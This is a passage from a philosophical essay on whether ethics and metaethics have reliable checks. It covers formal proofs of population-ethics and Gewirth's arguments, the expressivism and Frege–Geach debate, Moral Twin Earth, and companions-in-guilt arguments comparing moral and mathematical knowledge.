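Parent and Benzmüller report that, under two of the three definitions of obligation they tried, one can also avoid the contradiction by keeping transitivity for "strictly better" but dropping it for "at least as good". This depends on their treating each population as a proposition that can be true in several possible worlds. If each population were a single outcome, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A+" would imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the claim that A+ is at least as good. Isabelle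 can confirm that the formal claims are consistent, but people still have to decide whether those claims capture Parfit's.

### An impossibility theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems that make it unlikely that even a cleverer ranking of populations could avoid repugnant results. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) sets out a result of this kind, which shows that no ranking can avoid all of the following.

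- For any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.
- It can be better to add a few people who suffer horribly than to add many people whose lives are worth living.
- An unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with more welfare, both in total and on average.
- One population can be better than another of the same size in which every person is happier.
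- It can be bad to add a group of people, yet better to add a larger group who are worse off.

Theorems like this resemble Kenneth Kunen's proof in set theory that a proposed axiom contradicted the axiom of choice. They rule out a theory with every attractive feature. But while most set theorists agreed to keep the axiom of choice, there is no such agreement about which of the five results is the least bad. Giving up the assumption that the ranking is complete and transitive is not enough to avoid the problem, since Arrhenius's later theorems don't rely on it.

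### Gewirth's proof in Isabelle

Impossibility theorems show which claims we cannot consistently hold together. Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to prove a positive moral principle from premises that nobody who acts could deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* dates the argument to his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, the argument runs as follows.

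1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
6. The only reason I gave for this right is that I am an agent, so every agent has it.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. If the argument works, a person who denies others this right contradicts himself, just as he would by claiming that √2 is a fraction. People have disputed the argument for decades, mostly over whether its steps follow.

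Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote out Gewirth's argument in Isabelle in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), and they added a stronger version in April 2019. They say in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that they used his theory to demonstrate a technique and to assess whether his argument is valid, so they were not trying to defend Gewirth. They also report that they found and fixed some minor issues.

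Their commented proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, is more informative about what the argument needs. To get the conclusion, they had to add several premises, including these:

- Being an agent is an essential property of anyone who has it.
- If an agent regards something as necessarily good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (Gewirth himself said something close to this.)

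Isabelle verifies that the conclusion follows from these. But the premise about necessary goods goes from what an agent values to what ought to be the case, the step Hume asked moralists to explain. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest premise they could find that is strong enough to derive the conclusion.

Their formal "ought" also applies to states of affairs, without specifying who ought to bring them about. This matters because critics can accept that I ought to protect my freedom if I want to get anything done, but deny that my needs give you any duties. In the formal proof, "my freedom ought to obtain" leads directly to "nobody ought to interfere with it". The generalisation from "I" to everyone is purely logical, as Gewirth wanted, but the added premise already covers every agent's goods, and an egoist can reject that premise without contradicting himself.

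Fuenmayor and Benzmüller showed that their axioms are consistent by having a program find a model of them. The model has two possible situations and only one individual, so it does not test what happens when two people's freedoms conflict.

*Safety without alignment* (2023) presents the Isabelle proof as a path towards AI systems with morality. It states that if we accept Gewirth's argument, the principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence (an AI system with roughly the full range of human abilities). That condition matters because a system could reason flawlessly without accepting the argument's premise about necessary goods, and so might not respect anybody's rights.

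When a moral argument leads to a contradiction, the fault can lie in the logic used, which is rarely a concern in mathematics. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) gives an example from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed them unlawfully, it must erase them, and if it has processed them lawfully, an agreement with the customer may oblige it to keep them. In standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, these rules led to a contradiction once the company had processed some data unlawfully. Any statement follows from a contradiction in that logic, so an automated prover could derive a duty to kill somebody called Mary. With a different logic, which evaluates duties relative to the circumstances, the rules were consistent and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

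### Could AI systems write the proofs?

A 2026 proposal would have AI systems look for new proofs in moral philosophy. Known proofs such as Arrhenius's are not very hard mathematically, and the difficult part is finding plausible principles that conflict in a surprising way. An AI system could try far more combinations of principles than a person could, and a proof assistant could reject invalid proofs.

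A quick informal trial with the AI system Claude produced three proofs. One showed something fairly obvious, that being unsure which moral theory is right does not avoid Arrhenius's result. Another relied almost entirely on its definition of a term for its conclusion. The last was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Three attempts are weak evidence of what a longer search would find, but they show that validity is only a small part of what makes such a proof worth having.

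The proposal seems sound but limited. More impossibility theorems would show which principles cannot be combined, and attempts like the one on Gewirth's argument could expose unstated premises. But people would still have to choose which premise to drop after each new theorem, and the proposal includes no claim that AI systems would choose well.

### Is morality logical?

Moral questions might have definite answers even if nobody knows how to prove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued for something like this in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product of the two numbers is 6, although nobody searching the table would find a 6. Similarly, he says, we would not find justice by grinding the universe to powder, but we can still compare the universe with a logical standard of justice.

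Yudkowsky's example is a pie that three people discover at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks each should get a third, and Xannon thinks a fair division must give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky says that fairness here is a procedure that takes the facts as input and gives each person a third. If Zaire uses the word "fair" for another procedure, he is talking about something else, like someone who uses "number" for a geometrical figure.

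On this view, people who disagree about fairness may have reasoned badly from a shared standard, or they may be wrong about the facts, for example by thinking there are two pies. They may also have different standards in mind, in which case they want different things. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose only aim is to make paperclips. It works out what leads to more paperclips and never considers what is better, so it isn't mistaken about what is better.

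Wei Dai replied in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), also on LessWrong. He wrote that once we verify a mathematical proof, we can stop worrying that another proof might establish the opposite. We have no such method for moral arguments, and other moral arguments constantly overturn them. For all we know, our mood or the order in which we hear arguments could completely change our conclusions, so somebody thinking about fairness could be "just taking a random walk".

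The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticised both Dai and Yudkowsky in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). He argued against Dai that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning as well as proof, and that logicians can evaluate those too. He also considered disagreement very weak evidence, since people deny climate change and evolution all the time. He saw moral reasoning as applied logic, closer to mathematics than to literary criticism. But he rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it is "logic all the way down", because logic needs axioms, and he thought human nature supplies the axioms of ethics.

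Pigliucci is right that moral reasoning can be good without consisting of proofs. His comparison with climate change is less convincing, because Dai's complaint was mainly that we have no way to settle moral disputes, and scientists do have ways to settle whether the climate is warming. The finding that philosophers' answers depend on the order of the cases also supports Dai, although the effect falls well short of a random walk.

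Dai overstated the contrast in one respect, because anyone can verify the mere addition argument as thoroughly as a theorem about numbers. But someone who is certain that Z is not better than A can reverse the argument, combining this premise with two of the principles to prove that the remaining one is false. Both proofs are valid, so people must choose between them by which premises seem more credible.

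In the comments on Dai's essay, Yudkowsky agreed that his moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes others share and are not derived from axioms. He claimed only that those reasons have some exact description, which nobody has written down yet. Dai said he did not think careful moral reasoning was impossible, just that nobody knows how to do it yet. Their positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what would make a moral judgement true, while Dai's is about how we could find out. Even if there is a definite answer, it would not help the three people with the pie unless someone could calculate it.

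One commenter compared moral philosophers to the Pythagoreans, who also argued about numbers before later mathematicians made the concepts exact. Dai answered that some subjects might resist this treatment, and suggested the question of which sets really exist. This is a good example, because set theorists have exact definitions and valid proofs but still disagree about the continuum hypothesis. The commenter's comparison is a fair reason for patience, but the Pythagoreans already had reliable methods, such as multiplication, and moral philosophers have no clear equivalent.

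### The four questions applied to ethics

A moral proof can defeat a view that its author wants to keep. Parfit hoped to find a theory that avoided the Repugnant Conclusion without having equally bad implications, but admitted in 1984 that he had not found one. Later theorems suggest that no such theory exists. A thought experiment defeats a theory only if the theory's defender shares the judgement about the case, so the transplant case is most persuasive to people who are undecided.

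Opponents nearly always accept that the mere addition argument is valid, and they can agree on exactly which claims are jointly inconsistent. That is more than philosophers agree on in most disputes. They still disagree about which claim is false, and surveys on the footbridge case show that a substantial minority can disagree with the majority even about a single vivid case.

None of these methods is good at finding a false premise. Formalisation can find a missing one, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did with Gewirth's argument, but once the premise is added, Isabelle treats it like any other axiom. In reflective equilibrium, we give up whatever seems least credible, but deciding what that is relies on the same judgements that are in doubt.

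The checks take little effort to run. The transplant case only has to be imagined, and an ordinary computer verified the 82 problems in Parent and Benzmüller's main file in under two minutes. People need much longer to decide how to translate a moral argument into formal language. Wide reflective equilibrium takes the most work, because it involves considering every plausible principle and every argument for it, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish.

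## Does metaethics have a check of its own?

The transplant case can count against utilitarianism, but it is little evidence about what "wrong" means, because someone who thinks the surgeon must not kill can be a moral realist or an anti-realist, and so can someone who thinks he should. Philosophers therefore test metaethical theories mainly against how people talk and reason about morality. One such test concerns expressivism, and the debate over it is detailed enough to show whether this kind of evidence ever makes anyone change a theory.

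Expressivists think that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, these attitudes make up the meaning of ethical claims. The speaker is not reporting her disapproval either, just as someone who shouts "Ouch!" is not reporting a pain. Much of the theory's appeal comes from Hume's point that moral judgements move people to act, which is easier to explain if the judgements are attitudes than if they are beliefs.

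### The Frege–Geach problem

In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised an objection that expressivists are still trying to answer. Geach credited the idea behind it to Frege, who had distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. The standard example is a short argument:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
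3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

According to expressivists, anyone who asserts line 2 disapproves of lying. But a person who asserts line 1 may think lying is fine, and only mean that involving your brother would be no better. So if "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in line 2 and something else in line 1.

The argument would then rest on an ambiguity. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to inferring that Barclays is a shore because it is a bank and banks are shores. But the argument about lying is plainly valid, and people who disagree about lying can agree that it is valid.

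R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that everyone faces a similar problem. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but nobody concludes that "green" changes its meaning. The word "not" turns the truth conditions of the first sentence into those of the second. Hare thought "not" and "if" could work on attitudes or speech acts in the same way.

This answers Geach's charge of ambiguity, but the answer is incomplete until somebody says what "not" and "if" do to an attitude. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, points out that a uniform rule is not enough. We could stipulate that "not" turns every speech act into a promise to get married before July. That rule would be uniform, but it would not explain why "this is good" contradicts "this is not good".

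Some philosophers proposed a quicker solution. They suggested that calling "lying is wrong" true is just saying that lying is wrong, so expressivists can talk of moral truth and use the ordinary logic of true and false sentences. In reply, James Dreier invented the word "hiyo" and imagined people greeting Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". We can say that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but we still have no idea what "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton" means. That sentence is grammatical, so expressivists evidently need more than grammar and a thin notion of truth.

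### Blackburn's attitudes about attitudes

In 1984, Simon Blackburn made a serious attempt to keep Hare's promise. In one version of his proposal, line 1 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 has this combination. She therefore disapproves of her own state of mind, which Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility".

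In 1996 Mark van Roojen showed that this explanation proves too much. Consider a different argument:

1. It is wrong to disapprove of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

This argument is invalid, but on Blackburn's account it should be valid like the original, because the new line 1 expresses the same attitude as the old one. If a mind-reading tyrant would kill a hostage whenever somebody had one of these attitudes without the other, it might be wrong to have that combination even if getting your brother to lie were harmless.

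A person who rejects the conclusion of the original argument contradicts herself, whereas someone in Blackburn's fractured state is more like a person who thinks murder is wrong and murders anyway. Blackburn had already proposed a different account in 1988, based on what a speaker is committed to, and Woods thinks it avoids van Roojen's counterexample. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* (2023), van Roojen acknowledges that his objection can be resisted, for example by denying that two sentences have the same meaning whenever they express the same attitude in the everyday sense.

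### Gibbard's norms and worlds

Allan Gibbard took another approach in 1990. He paired each possible world, which settles all the ordinary facts, with each complete set of norms, which settles whether any act is forbidden, permitted or required. A judgement rules out some of these pairs. For the argument about lying, we can ignore the worlds and consider only four kinds of norms.

| Lying | Getting your brother to lie | Ruled out by |
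|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Neither premise |
| Forbidden | Permitted | "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" |
| Permitted | Forbidden | "Lying is wrong" |
| Permitted | Permitted | "Lying is wrong" |

Only norms that forbid both acts are consistent with both premises, so the conclusion follows. Gibbard's system can also handle sentences that mix morality and fact, such as "stealing is wrong or grass is green", because each pair contains a world as well as norms.

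It is hard to say what makes the system expressivist. A moral realist could use the same pairs to represent beliefs about which acts have the property of being wrong. It shows which judgements conflict, but an expressivist also has to say what attitudes these judgements are and why they conflict.

### Unwin's missing negation

Nicholas Unwin (1999) exposed this gap with a simple test in *Quasi-realism, negation and the Frege-Geach problem*. We rewrite "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong" as "Jon disapproves of stealing", then add "not" to each sentence wherever it fits. There are three ways to negate the report of a moral judgement but only two ways to negate the report of an attitude.

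| What Jon thinks | Jon's attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of stealing |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong | Jon disapproves of not stealing |

If Jon has never considered the matter, he fits the top row but not the middle one. If he thinks stealing is a duty, he fits the bottom row.

*How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* (Schroeder 2008) gives a short proof that no kind of disapproval can fill the gap, provided disapproval works like belief, so that two instances of it conflict when their objects are incompatible. The proof runs as follows, with whistling as the example.

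1. Suppose "whistling is not wrong" voices disapproval of something, *x*. It contradicts "whistling is wrong", so *x* must be incompatible with whistling.
2. Suppose "not whistling is not wrong" voices disapproval of *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* must be incompatible with not whistling.
3. So anyone who does *x* is not whistling, and anyone who does *y* is whistling. Nobody can do both, so *x* and *y* are incompatible.
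4. So "whistling is not wrong" and "not whistling is not wrong" contradict each other.

But they obviously don't, since most of us think we may whistle or not as we please.

Most expressivists responded by adding another attitude, tolerance, for the middle row. Schroeder objected that this leaves the main thing unexplained. Believing that grass is green conflicts with believing that it isn't because the contents of the two beliefs can't both be true. If tolerance is a completely separate attitude from disapproval, it is unclear why having both towards stealing is inconsistent. The same problem arises with "and", "or" and "every". Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted that each more complex moral sentence expresses a new kind of attitude. Schroeder thought their account elegantly listed what needed explaining but did not explain it.

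Gibbard had trouble here too. In 2003 he replaced norms with the complete plans of imaginary agents who have decided what to do in every situation. As Schroeder reads him, these agents are never neutral, so if they don't plan to avoid stealing, they plan to steal. That makes "stealing is not wrong" equivalent to "not stealing is wrong". Dreier proposed in 2006 that the agents could be indifferent between two options without being undecided, but expressivists would then have to explain how indifference differs from indecision.

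### Schroeder's *Being For*

Schroeder worked out his own solution in his 2008 book *Being For*. He asked why the word "green" causes no such trouble. Someone who thinks that grass is green has a general attitude, belief, towards grass being green, so a "not" can go between the attitude and the property. He gave moral judgements the same structure. Someone who thinks that stealing is wrong is *for* blaming people for stealing, where being for something is a general positive attitude. Jon can now fail to be for blaming for stealing, be for *not* blaming for stealing, or be for blaming for *not* stealing, which fills all three rows.

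The argument about lying also comes out valid. Line 1 expresses being for either not blaming for lying or blaming for getting your brother to lie. Line 2 expresses being for blaming for lying. To deny line 3 is to be for not blaming for getting your brother to lie. Nobody could do all three together, so the attitudes conflict if, as with intention, it is inconsistent to be for things that can't be done together.

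Schroeder does not believe expressivism, and he went on to work out what it would commit its supporters to. "Stealing is wrong or the sky is blue" is inconsistent with the pair "stealing is not wrong" and "the sky is not blue". To explain this in the same way, all three sentences must express the same attitude. An expressivist therefore has to treat the belief that the sky is blue as another case of being for something, such as being for proceeding as if the sky is blue. This is awkward for a theory that gets much of its appeal from a sharp contrast between beliefs and attitudes.

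It also creates a new problem with "not". Under the rule for negation, "the sky is not blue" expresses being for *not* proceeding as if the sky is blue. But someone with no opinion about the sky could be for that too. Schroeder repaired the account by making every sentence express a pair of attitudes. In a review also titled *Being For*, Mabrito (2009) reports that the repaired system handles a language with ordinary logic and both moral and factual words. The system fails or needs wildly implausible assumptions for tense, words like "might", and above all "most". Schroeder concluded that "expressivism should not inspire our confidence".

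### Where the dispute stands

Schroeder's pessimism depends on his claim that expressivists have to build their theory roughly as he did. Mabrito doubts this claim and argues that whatever makes two contradictory beliefs defective might also explain a clash between two different attitudes, for example if their aims can't both be achieved. He also finds a possible flaw in Schroeder's own account, which describes someone who is sure that either stealing or murder is wrong, but not sure which, as being for blaming for one or the other. That sounds as if she doesn't mind which is blamed, when she is actually undecided about which is wrong.

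Other philosophers combine the two sides in hybrid theories, in which "murder is wrong" expresses both a belief that murder has some property and disapproval of things with that property. The belief explains the logic of moral arguments. But if the property depends on the speaker's attitudes, it could change when she changes her mind halfway through an argument, and Geach's charge of ambiguity would apply again. Fixing the property for all speakers avoids this, but makes expressivism less different from the theories it was meant to replace.

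Newer proposals reject Schroeder's restriction more directly. Incurvati and Schlöder derive the meaning of "not" from a basic clash between assent and dissent. They argue that this leaves no more unexplained than Schroeder's approach, which also has to stipulate an inconsistency. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* finds hidden structure in words such as "forbidden" and "permissible", which provides a place for the missing "not". Woods considers none of the objections to expressivism conclusive and thinks expressivist theories of meaning are still at a very early stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people disagree about what the problem is, since some want to show that moral inferences are valid and others only to explain why we make them.

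### The open question argument

Moral realists have had to change their theories as well. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore argued against identifying goodness with any natural property, such as pleasure. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" But we can sensibly ask whether a sadist's pleasure is good. Moore thought we could raise the same doubt about any natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. That conclusion raises the access problem, since it is hard to see how we could detect such a property. As McPherson notes, non-cognitivists, who include today's expressivists, adopted the argument. They could say that the question stays open because calling something good adds an attitude to the description.

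The usual reply is that Moore's test detects only whether two terms mean the same thing. For most of history, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Chemists had to discover this, because nobody could have learned it from the meaning of the word "water". Richard Boyd and other realists suggested that moral words work similarly. On their view, "good" refers to whichever natural property ultimately governs our use of the word, and we may have to investigate to find out which property that is. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth*, calls "water is H₂O" a synthetic definition and says that such definitions would give realists a fairly straightforward answer to Moore.

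### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons attacked this reply in the early 1990s by adapting a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the stuff in its rivers, which the inhabitants call "water", isn't H₂O. If we say "water is H₂O" and they say "water is not H₂O", we don't disagree, because we are talking about different liquids.

On Moral Twin Earth, the word that differs is "right". Suppose our use of it is governed by what produces the best results, and theirs by certain duties, whatever the results. We say it is right to push the man off the footbridge, and they say it isn't. On Boyd's theory, both statements could be true, since the two words refer to different properties. But most readers feel that the two groups really disagree about what to do with the man. *Moral Twin Earth (2011)* argues that since we have no such feeling about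 water, moral words probably don't work like "water".

Realists have given many answers. One accepts that we disagree with the twins but denies that this requires our words and theirs to share a meaning. Two friends who plan incompatible holidays, for example, disagree even if neither has said anything false. This may be right, but a realist who gives this answer has to explain part of moral disagreement as a conflict between plans, much as an expressivist would. Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, the view that a moral word and some natural description have the same meaning, and argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for it.

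Others question the intuition itself. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that it is unreliable, while Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (2021), Wisdom observed that nobody had tested the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of replies. This is surprising, because philosophers could ask ordinary speakers whether the inhabitants of the two planets disagree. The answers would be some evidence about what moral words mean, but not about whether anything is wrong.

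Philosophers still use the Moral Twin Earth case. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual (2026)* describes a visitor there who knows all the truths about what is right in both senses of the word, but still has to decide which sense to act on. Justin Clarke-Doane raises a similar open question against pluralists.

### Progress or endless repair?

These objections changed people's theories. Naturalists can no longer just offer a short synonym for "good", and expressivists have to explain "if" and "not" as well as "stealing is wrong". Van Roojen's counterexample is the clearest case, because nearly everyone can see that his second argument is invalid, whatever they think about lying. Judgements about what follows from what depend less on a person's moral outlook than judgements about footbridge cases do, which gives metaethics an advantage over ethics.

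Yet expressivism, naturalist realism and Moore's kind of realism all survived. One could still see slow progress, since the question in 1960 was whether an expressivist could give "wrong" a single meaning, and by 2008 it was whether she could handle the word "most". Schroeder wrote in *Getting Noncognitivism out of the Woods* that accountability to details separates a discipline from a mere subject, and the dispute over expressivism meets that standard better than most of philosophy. Woods adds that not having solved a problem yet is different from being unable to solve it.

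A less generous explanation is that a family of theories can always be repaired. "Some version of expressivism is true" is a claim that something exists, so refuting it requires a proof that no version can work, not just refutations of individual versions. Schroeder came close to such a proof by proving that disapproval alone is not enough and arguing that only his structure was left. But his argument assumes that expressivists may not take a clash between two different attitudes as basic. His opponents reject that assumption, much as philosophers can respond to Arrhenius's theorem by choosing which principle to give up.

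Geometers also repaired Euler's formula many times, but they eventually proved it for every solid meeting the stated conditions. To match this, expressivists would need a complete account of how moral words behave in every kind of sentence. That is a lot to ask when linguists still struggle with some of the same constructions in ordinary factual language.

The quality of the repairs is probably a better guide than their number. Schroeder's repair explained many inferences from one assumption, and it revealed drawbacks that critics and defenders could both examine. Adding a new attitude whenever a new sentence causes trouble is closer to what Lakatos called monster-barring. So the record supports the hopeful reading for particular versions and the less generous one for whole families. Schroeder and Mabrito agree on much of what an expressivist would have to accept, but they have no agreed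 way to decide when that is too much to accept.

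## If moral knowledge is suspect, is mathematical knowledge suspect too?

Moore's kind of moral realism leaves it unclear how anybody could detect goodness, and sceptics conclude that nobody can. Yet hardly anyone doubts that the number 7 is prime, although nobody can see or touch it either.

J. L. Mackie was a moral error theorist, who thought that moral judgements are meant to state facts but that there are no such facts. In 1977 he advised his opponents to look for "companions in guilt", other beliefs that his arguments would undermine along with moral ones. The argument that uses mathematics as the companion runs as follows.

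1. If the objection shows that nobody has moral knowledge, it also shows that nobody has mathematical knowledge.
2. People do have mathematical knowledge.
3. So the objection does not show that nobody has moral knowledge.

Cowie and Rowland, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on such arguments, illustrate the strategy with an example. Suppose someone denies that there are moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. People also disagree about the age of the Earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and young-Earth creationists at about 6,000. Neither side concludes that the Earth has no age, so disagreement alone cannot show that there are no moral facts.

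A determined sceptic can reverse the argument, just as people can reverse the mere addition argument. If he is sure that the objection is sound, he can accept line 1 and conclude that nobody has mathematical knowledge either. That would sound absurd as a denial that we know 2 + 2 = 4, but the objections below concern the more specific claim that mathematicians know facts about abstract objects that exist independently of us. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, more philosophers rejected such objects than accepted them. Someone who rejects them still has to say what mathematicians know, perhaps that certain theorems follow from certain axioms, but the argument does not show that he is inconsistent. It is strongest against people who are realists about mathematics and anti-realists about morality.

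### The access problem

We can explain why people are usually right about whether there is a cup on the table. The cup reflects light into their eyes, and if somebody takes it away, they soon stop believing it is there. Most realists about mathematics think numbers have no effects at all, so they can't explain mathematical beliefs this way. Paul Benacerraf raised this difficulty in 1973, and Hartry Field gave it its standard form in 1989. Field asked realists to explain why mathematicians' beliefs are reliably true. He argued that if this seems impossible to explain in principle, we have a reason to stop believing in mathematical objects, whatever else supports that belief. Topey (2020), in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, describes the resulting choice, in which we must reject either the theory that makes our reliability inexplicable or the beliefs themselves.

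Many moral realists face the same demand. Cruelty has obvious effects, such as the victim's screams, but these realists hold that its wrongness is a further fact with no effects of its own. They have to explain how we detect that wrongness.

Field wanted an explanation of why mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical facts, which is different from a justification for those beliefs. A woman who has no reason to distrust her thermometer is justified in believing that the temperature is 20 degrees when it reads 20. But this doesn't explain why the readings match the temperature. An engineer could explain it by pointing out that the liquid expands as it warms, and Field wanted a comparable explanation for mathematics.

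T. M. Scanlon answered that we discover both mathematical and moral truths by thinking about them in the right way. His mathematical example was the axiom of pairing. He found it obviously true that for any two sets there is a set with just those two as members. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, suggests as a moral parallel that extreme pain is bad for the person who feels it. Scanlon's answer may explain why we are justified in believing both claims, but it does less to explain why claims that seem obvious tend to be true. Some are false, such as the principle that every condition determines a set, which can seem obvious until one hears Russell's paradox.

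Philosophers disagree about what would satisfy Field. Baras (2020), in *Our reliability is in principle explainable*, proposed two accounts of the kind of explanation Field needed and argued that realists could in principle provide one. Justin Clarke-Doane argued in *What is the Benacerraf Problem?* that no intelligible problem meets all the conditions people have placed on the Benacerraf problem. If either is right, moral realists can answer the objection directly and don't need mathematics as a companion.

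### Two lions

In 2006 Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each based the worry on evolution. Parents who thought it good to look after their children would have left more descendants than parents who didn't, so natural selection would have favoured that belief whether or not it was true. Street argued that if selection led us to the moral truth, moral realists must regard that as a massive coincidence. She rejected realism for this reason, whereas Joyce concluded that moral beliefs may be unjustified.

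In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane gives an everyday example of how a belief's origin can undermine it. A man tells us about a new species of bird, and we then find out he is a pathological liar. We no longer have a reason to think the species exists, though we have not learned that it doesn't.

Joyce thought arithmetic was safe from this kind of argument. He said his reasoning would be reduced to absurdity if it also showed that nobody is justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He therefore accepted line 2 of the companions-in-guilt argument and had to reject line 1. He rejected it on the ground that we cannot see how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors survive unless the belief was true.

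Clarke-Doane illustrates Joyce's point with two creatures hiding behind bushes. One believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and the other that 1 + 1 = 0. Each sees one lion to the left and one to the right. The second creature is more likely to walk out and get eaten, apparently because 1 + 1 really is 2.

Clarke-Doane replies that we can explain the second creature's death without mentioning numbers. "1 + 1 = 2" is a claim about the numbers 1 and 2 and the operation of addition. The creature's fate depends on a truth of logic about lions:

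1. There is a lion on the left, and no other lion is on the left.
2. There is a lion on the right, and no other lion is on the right.
3. No lion is on both sides.
4. So there is a lion and another lion, and every lion on either side is one of these.

The claim in line 4, that there are two lions, can be expressed using only words such as "a", "another" and "every". A creature that expected no lions would be in danger even if the number 2 did not exist. If so, the usefulness of arithmetical beliefs does not depend on facts about numbers, just as the usefulness of moral beliefs does not depend on moral facts.

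Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong object that a truth about lions is not general enough, because it does not explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 also helps with cliffs, berries and enemies. Clarke-Doane considers replacing the truth about lions with a logical truth about all properties, but admits that many philosophers find knowledge of such truths as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests a pattern with blanks that we can fill in with "lion" or "cliff". This seems adequate, since each creature met particular dangers and never had to deal with all properties at once.

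The reply defeats Joyce's argument as he stated it, but part of his contrast between mathematics and morality still holds. Anyone who applies "1 + 1 = 0" to lions will make false predictions about them, some of them fatal. Natural selection could therefore have brought our arithmetic into line with logical facts about ordinary things. There is no similar account of how it brought our moral beliefs into line with moral facts, rather than with whatever helped our ancestors raise children. A mathematical realist who relies on this difference must still explain how being right about lions helps us to be right about numbers.

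Clarke-Doane also denies that we can show a belief is no coincidence just by showing that the explanation of the belief implies its truth. Logical truths follow from any premises, so every explanation implies them. By that standard, we could show in a sentence that our logical beliefs are no coincidence, and he thinks it can't be that easy.

### Could we easily have been wrong?

Debunkers often ask what we would have believed if the moral facts had been different. Michael Ruse imagined two worlds, identical except that only one has an objective morality, and said people would think and act the same way in both. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false, as with the belief about the cup. Ruse was denying that moral beliefs are sensitive in this sense.

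Clarke-Doane answers that most people who believe in basic moral truths think they are necessary. If torturing a child for fun is wrong, it is necessarily wrong, so there is no possible world in which it is fine and we still condemn it. Cowie asks whether this is just a trick, since we can at least conceive of the moral facts being different. But mathematics is no better off, since Field himself remarked that we would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different. Clarke-Doane adds that if atoms in the shape of a chair had failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed in chairs. The same objection therefore applies to nearly every belief in a necessary truth, not only to moral beliefs.

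A belief is safe if we could not easily have held a false one in its place. Clarke-Doane points out that, ironically, the more strongly evolution pushed us towards our basic moral beliefs, the less easily we could have had different ones. If those beliefs are also necessarily true, they are safe. He doesn't claim that evolution did make them so hard to avoid, and one might doubt it, because people's moral beliefs vary far more than their beliefs about small numbers. But the worry that we could easily have believed otherwise also arises for parts of mathematics. Clarke-Doane argues in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that disputes over axioms come down to differences in intuition, and that we need to explain why our intuitions are reliable to the extent that we could easily have had others.

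He also suggests, more tentatively, that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. This would leave debunkers with few arguments, but it seems too strong. Suppose a hypnotist makes all his clients believe that a certain 50-digit number is prime. He picked the number years ago without testing it and would never use another. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, and his clients could not easily have formed a different belief. But a client who discovers where her belief came from should stop relying on it until somebody tests the number.

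The hypnotist's clients have no explanation of why their belief should match the facts, and some philosophers now think debunking arguments are really about such explanations. According to Cowie and Rowland, Cowie considered whether this version of the argument distinguishes morality from mathematics, and was mildly surprised to conclude that it works equally well or badly against both.

### Clarke-Doane's case for parity

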